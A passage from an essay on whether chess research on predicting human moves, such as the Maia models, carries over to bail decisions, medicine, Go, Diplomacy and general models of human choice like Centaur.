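Much of the interest in chess comes from the hope that the results apply to more important decisions. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg mention medicine, law, hiring and lending, where people will probably keep deciding alongside machines even if the machines become better at making the decisions.

### The fruit-fly argument

The Soviet mathematician Alexander Kronrod seems to have been the first to compare chess with the fruit fly, in the mid-1960s, when he had to justify using scarce computer time on a game. McCarthy, a founder of AI research, explained the comparison in *The Fruitfly on the Fly* (1989). He imagined a critic telling the geneticist Thomas Hunt Morgan in 1910 that elephants are far more useful than fruit flies. Morgan could have answered that flies produce a new generation in two weeks, that thousands fit in a bottle, and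 that they are cheap to feed. In *Making Computer Chess More Scientific* (1989), McCarthy added that chess lets researchers compare programs with people at every level of ability, and that different positions call for different kinds of thinking.

McCarthy wanted to learn how to build intelligent machines. The argument for using chess to study human decisions has a similar structure:

1. Chess decisions are plentiful, well recorded and easy to grade.
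2. People make them with abilities that they also use elsewhere.
3. The results don't depend on features that chess has and other decisions lack.
4. Results from chess therefore tell us something about other decisions.

It is doubtful that results from chess carry over to other decisions, even though chess is convenient to study and players plausibly use general abilities, since they recognise patterns, work out consequences and decide how long to think. Results from fruit flies carried over to people because both species inherit genes in much the same way. No theory gives a similar reason to expect mistakes in chess and mistakes in a hospital to have the same causes.

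Some chess results need less confirmation from other fields than others. Weakened engines don't choose the moves that weak players choose. This one counterexample disproves the general assumption that a program reduced to a person's level will decide as that person does, so nobody should make that assumption in medicine or law without evidence. But the finding that a position's difficulty predicts blunders better than the player's rating does could easily be reversed elsewhere. In a hospital where most cases are routine and the staff range from students to consultants, skill might predict errors better than difficulty does.

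McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg claim only that their work may "suggest a road map" for other fields. Researchers would record individual decisions, check whether existing AI systems predict them, and, if not, train a model on people's choices. They would then test whether the model is most accurate for people at the skill level it was meant to match. This procedure could be useful even in a field where none of the findings from chess hold.

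### Did chess lead AI research astray?

A convenient research subject can also narrow a field. Ensmenger (2011), in *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?*, points out that fruit flies suited research on inheritance, which flourished while geneticists neglected embryology. He argues that chess similarly narrowed AI research by focusing it on minimax search.

In 1950, Claude Shannon published the first article on programming a computer to play chess. He preferred a program that would consider only promising moves, as people do, but the method he described in detail was brute-force search. This method was easy to program, kept working despite programmers' mistakes, and improved with faster computers. Tournaments rewarded winning, and from 1980 there was a $100,000 prize for the first program to beat a reigning world champion. By then, programmers had almost abandoned other methods.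 The programs kept getting stronger, but in Ensmenger's view they contributed little to the theory of human or machine thinking.

McCarthy wrote in 1989 that computer chess had become a sport and a business, and that both encouraged secrecy. One of his examples was an endgame in which White's king has to walk around a wall of pawns to capture one of them. A person sees the plan and checks that Black's king can't interfere. If White's king started further away, the plan would take 14 moves instead of 10 but be no harder for a person to find. The programs at that year's computer championship all solved the position within 20 seconds by brute force, but this didn't show how people solve it. After IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, McCarthy wrote that computer chess had developed as genetics might have if geneticists had concentrated on breeding fruit flies for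 racing.

One reply is that this criticism applies to programs built to win, while much current research studies what people do. Ensmenger himself notes that research on fruit flies revived when geneticists brought wild flies into the laboratory and began to study populations. Computer chess, he wrote, "had no such second act". He was writing before Lichess began its archive of games by ordinary players, which arguably gave chess a second act, and before AlphaZero, whose learning method works in Go and shogi as well as chess. Kasparov has since argued that chess is still a "laboratory of cognition" despite the dominance of machines.

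The criticism still has some force, because move-matching accuracy is attractive in the same way tournament results were, as a single number that is easy to compute and usually rises with bigger networks and more data. Developers keep improving it, but hardly anyone has tested whether people learn more from a model that predicts human moves than from an ordinary engine.

### What most decisions lack

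Bail decisions show how much of chess research depends on the game's unusual features. Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan, who also worked on the tablebase study, examined these decisions with Himabindu Lakkaraju, Jure Leskovec and Jens Ludwig in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018). After an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. In New York City, where most of the data came from, the law required judges to consider only the risk that the defendant would fail to return to court.

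| | Chess | Bail |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | To win, or at least draw | To avoid missed court dates, though judges may also care about violence, fairness and the harm that jail does |
| Information | Player and engine both see the whole position | The judge sees the defendant and hears the lawyers, while an algorithm has only the file |
| Options | Usually a few dozen legal moves | Release, jail, or bail of some amount |
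| Standard | An engine or tablebase can grade every option | The outcome is known only for people who were free before trial |
| Record | Every move and often the clock | The decision and the file, but not all that the judge noticed |

Bail decisions have a short list of options, but many other decisions don't, such as how to treat a patient with several illnesses or how to word a contract. Measures like blunder potential, the share of options that are mistakes, aren't well defined when nobody can list the options.

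The missing outcomes are a more serious problem. A chess engine can evaluate a move that nobody played, but nobody can observe whether a jailed defendant would have come to court. Suppose that 10% of released defendants with a certain kind of record miss their court date, and that judges jailed another 100 people with similar records. If the judges chose those 100 at random, about 10 of them would have missed court if released. If the judges picked out people who seemed evasive, the number might have been 40. The court files can't show which number is right, because none of the 100 had the chance to miss court.

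The bail researchers partly solved this problem by comparing judges who handled similar cases but differed in leniency. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and a strict one releases 80. The researchers know the outcomes for all 90 defendants the lenient judge released. An algorithm can choose the ten riskiest of them to jail, and the researchers can then compare the outcomes of the remaining 80 with those of the 80 the strict judge released. They estimated that an algorithm could reduce crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduce jailing by up to 41.9% without more crime. These estimates count failing to appear in court as a crime.

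The rules of chess define what counts as a win, but the researchers studying judges' jailing decisions had to choose which goals to check. A judge who jails someone likely to return to court may have misjudged the risk or may be worried about a victim, so even perfect forecasts of missed court dates wouldn't show which decisions were mistakes. The researchers therefore checked other outcomes and found that an algorithm could also reduce violent crime and racial disparities in jailing.

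Judges may also have information that the algorithm lacks. If a judge jails a person whom the algorithm rates as safe, the judge may have reacted to something in the courtroom that isn't in the file. A chess player who rejects an engine's move has no extra information about the position, but may know something about the opponent.

### Who the players are

The people in the chess data are also unusual. Most play online because they enjoy the game, usually with nothing at stake but rating points. Their games are also fast. Anderson and colleagues used amateur games with three minutes per player, and McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg describe typical Lichess games as giving each player 3 to 10 minutes. In a 40-move game, a player with ten minutes has an average of 15 seconds per move. Results from such quick decisions may not apply to a decision that takes a week.

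The archive records games rather than sampling people, so one person who has played 5,000 games contributes about as many moves as 500 people who have played ten each. People who gave up early hardly appear. The game files don't include age or education, so researchers can't re-weight the data to resemble a wider population.

Chess players also learn within minutes whether they have won, and can then use an engine to find their mistakes, whereas a judge never learns what a jailed defendant would have done if released. People who practise for years without such feedback may make different kinds of mistakes, and may be less aware of them.

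Many of the highest-rated accounts on Lichess are bots or have been flagged for breaking the site's rules. Carlson found that these accounts made up 12% to 42% of his unfiltered samples at ratings of 2800 to 2900, 59% to 77% at 2900 to 3000, and 76% to 98% above 3000. There were almost none at ordinary club ratings. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg judged that the database consists almost entirely of genuine human games, which is reasonable for the players they mainly studied, rated 1100 to 1900, but wrong for the highest ratings.

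Tournament records cover slower games with more at stake than those in the Lichess archive, but mostly between experts. Neither source covers the many people who make an important decision only a few times in their lives, such as choosing a mortgage or agreeing to an operation.

### Copying choices and sharing values

Maia, which only predicts human moves, matches more of them than Stockfish, which plays to win as people do. A system can therefore pursue the same goal as a person without making the same choices.

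Chess players agree on what winning is. When two of them choose different moves, it is usually because one understands the position better, and an engine can often show which one. In other decisions, people also differ in what they want, so it may be impossible to tell from their choices alone whether they differ in ability or in values.

Suppose a defendant has a 10% chance of missing court. One judge wrongly puts the chance at 20% and jails anyone above 15%. Another correctly puts it at 10% and jails anyone above 8%. Both jail this defendant, but only the first judge makes a mistake by their own standard. A model trained on either judge's decisions would learn to jail such defendants, and its accuracy wouldn't show whether it had copied a false belief or a strict standard.

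If a judge mistakenly detains a defendant whom the judge's own values favour releasing, a system that shared those values would release the defendant. It would therefore match the judge's decisions less often than a good imitator would. High behavioural alignment is therefore not a sign of shared values, and where people often make mistakes, it can mean that a system reproduces them. Chess researchers can measure behavioural alignment so cleanly partly because they don't have to ask what people should want.

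### Predicting errors in order to help

A model that copies people's mistakes can still be useful, because helping someone requires knowing what they are likely to do as well as what would be best. A teacher who can predict a pupil's mistake can set an exercise on it. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg argue that a program that can predict when people of different skill levels are likely to go wrong would be a valuable guide. They also warn that an algorithm can approach a problem so differently from a person that its approach is dangerous to follow.

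An error predictor is less useful when errors are rare. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg's best network was right about 72% of the time on a test in which half the moves were blunders. Suppose a predictor checks 1,000 decisions, 50 of which are errors. If it catches 72% of the errors and wrongly flags 28% of the sound decisions, it flags 36 errors and 266 sound decisions. Only 12% of its warnings are correct, so people would probably start to ignore them.

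The same predictor would be much more useful for deciding what to check. A reviewer who rechecked 302 of the 1,000 decisions would come across about 15 errors by choosing at random, and 36 by following the predictor. The reviewer would still have to recognise the errors. In chess an engine can do that, but many other fields would need a second expert, who might make the same mistake.

Training an error predictor also requires past decisions labelled right or wrong. A hospital may have these where a later test showed whether the diagnosis was correct. Without such labels, a model can predict that a person will depart from the usual choice, but not that the person will be wrong. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg's other task, predicting which positions many people get wrong, may be easier to adapt. An organisation could use such predictions to find the forms, instructions or cases that confuse most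 people, and change those instead of warning each person.

### Go and Diplomacy

The best evidence that the chess results carry over to other decisions comes from other games. Since 2024, the strong open-source Go engine KataGo has included a second network that predicts the moves of human players at a given rank. For professionals, the network also takes the year of the game as an input, because playing styles have changed. KataGo can combine this network with its search to play in a human style.

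Jacob and colleagues trained a Go network on about 73,000 professional games played from 1900 to 2014 and tested it on games from 2015 and 2016. The network predicted 57.8% of the moves. Adding a search that stayed close to the network's predictions of human moves raised this to 58.5%, a small gain like the one they found in chess.

Carlson applied his chess method to Go, using KataGo's human network to supply the likely moves and KataGo's search to score them. The search scores made no real difference to predictions for strong amateurs. For professionals, they reduced the average penalty −log p by 1.8% in games from 2014 and 2015 and by 2.2% in games from 2025. The difference between the two periods could easily be due to chance. The earlier games were played before superhuman Go programs appeared, so the improvement in predicting them can't come from players having memorised those programs'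 moves. This supports Carlson's view that the search represents the players' own calculation. That is harder to establish in chess, because strong players have long studied with engines.

The board game Diplomacy is a harder test of how far the chess results carry. Seven players give orders to their armies and fleets at the same time, and they must both cooperate and compete. Jacob and colleagues used a version in which players can't send messages. One program trained by self-play from scratch predicted 29.1% of people's orders, and another that started from a network trained on human games predicted 37.8%. As with chess engines, programs that searched for good orders matched the orders of strong players more often than those of weak players.

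Jacob and colleagues then tried a search that stayed close to human play. At one setting, it predicted people's orders about as well as the human-trained network, but didn't clearly improve the predictions as it had in chess and Go. It also scored 1.4 times as many points in games against copies of that network. When allowed to stray further from human play, it beat ordinary search both at predicting people and at scoring points. In games among players drawn at random from a pool of eight programs, this version won an average of 32.9% of the points, compared with 7.9% for the human-trained network. An equal share would have been 14.3%.

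Staying closer to human play made the Diplomacy program stronger, but the strongest chess engines don't need to do this. In a two-player game where one player's gain is the other's loss, a good enough strategy works against any opponent, and a program can find it by playing itself. In Diplomacy, the best order depends on what six other players will do. Jacob and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car at a four-way stop, which has to follow the local drivers' conventions rather than a solution it worked out alone. Many decisions in ordinary life also depend on what other people will do, so models of human behaviour may matter more there than in chess.

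### One model for many psychology experiments

Games still have fixed rules and complete records. Binz and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, studied more varied decisions. They wanted a single model of human choice instead of a separate one for each task, so they further trained Llama 3.1, a general-purpose language model, on descriptions of 160 psychology experiments and the choices people made in them. The data contain more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people. According to Pirolli (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, the resulting model, Centaur, predicted people's choices better than every specialised model it was compared with.

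Centaur shows that researchers can train a model on human choices in many tasks at once, without an engine or a rating system. It also drew strong criticism. Pirolli argues that it leads towards a unified model of behaviour without cognition. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) objects that similar choices don't show similar thinking, because a system could give the same answers as people without thinking as they do. This objection also applies to models that predict human chess moves. In McCarthy's endgame, for example, the programs and a person reached the same move by different means. The objection matters less to someone who only wants to predict the move.

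Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) accept in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* that a model can be useful without explaining anything. AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins without simulating how they fold, and a model that behaved like a person could help psychologists test an experiment before recruiting participants. But such a model has to behave like a person when it runs by itself, and predicting a person's next choice is a weaker test.

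Suppose someone chooses between two slot machines 100 times. The first machine pays out more often until halfway, when the odds switch, and the person changes to the second machine after 55 choices. A rule that always predicts a repeat of the last choice is right 98 times out of 99, but only because each prediction starts from the person's actual last choice. If the same rule were used to make the choices, starting with the first machine, it would never switch to the second.

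Namazova and colleagues tested Centaur on a task of this kind. It predicted the next choice better than the original Llama model did, but when it ran by itself it adapted more weakly to the switch, and in some runs it never adapted. In a second task, people explore more when they have more choices left in which to use what they learn. Centaur predicted their choices about as well as a specialised model, but its own choices didn't show this pattern. In a card-sorting test that wasn't in its training data, it did worse than a specialised model at both predicting people and behaving like them.

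These tests cover only three of the many tasks Centaur might handle. The choices in the slot-machine test came from a simple learning program instead of people, and the exploration test compared predictions on only six people. But the failures are large enough to show that accurate prediction doesn't guarantee realistic behaviour. Chess models with similar accuracy can also play at quite different strengths. A chess model is easier to check, because it can play complete games at any hour against people whose ratings show how strong it should be.
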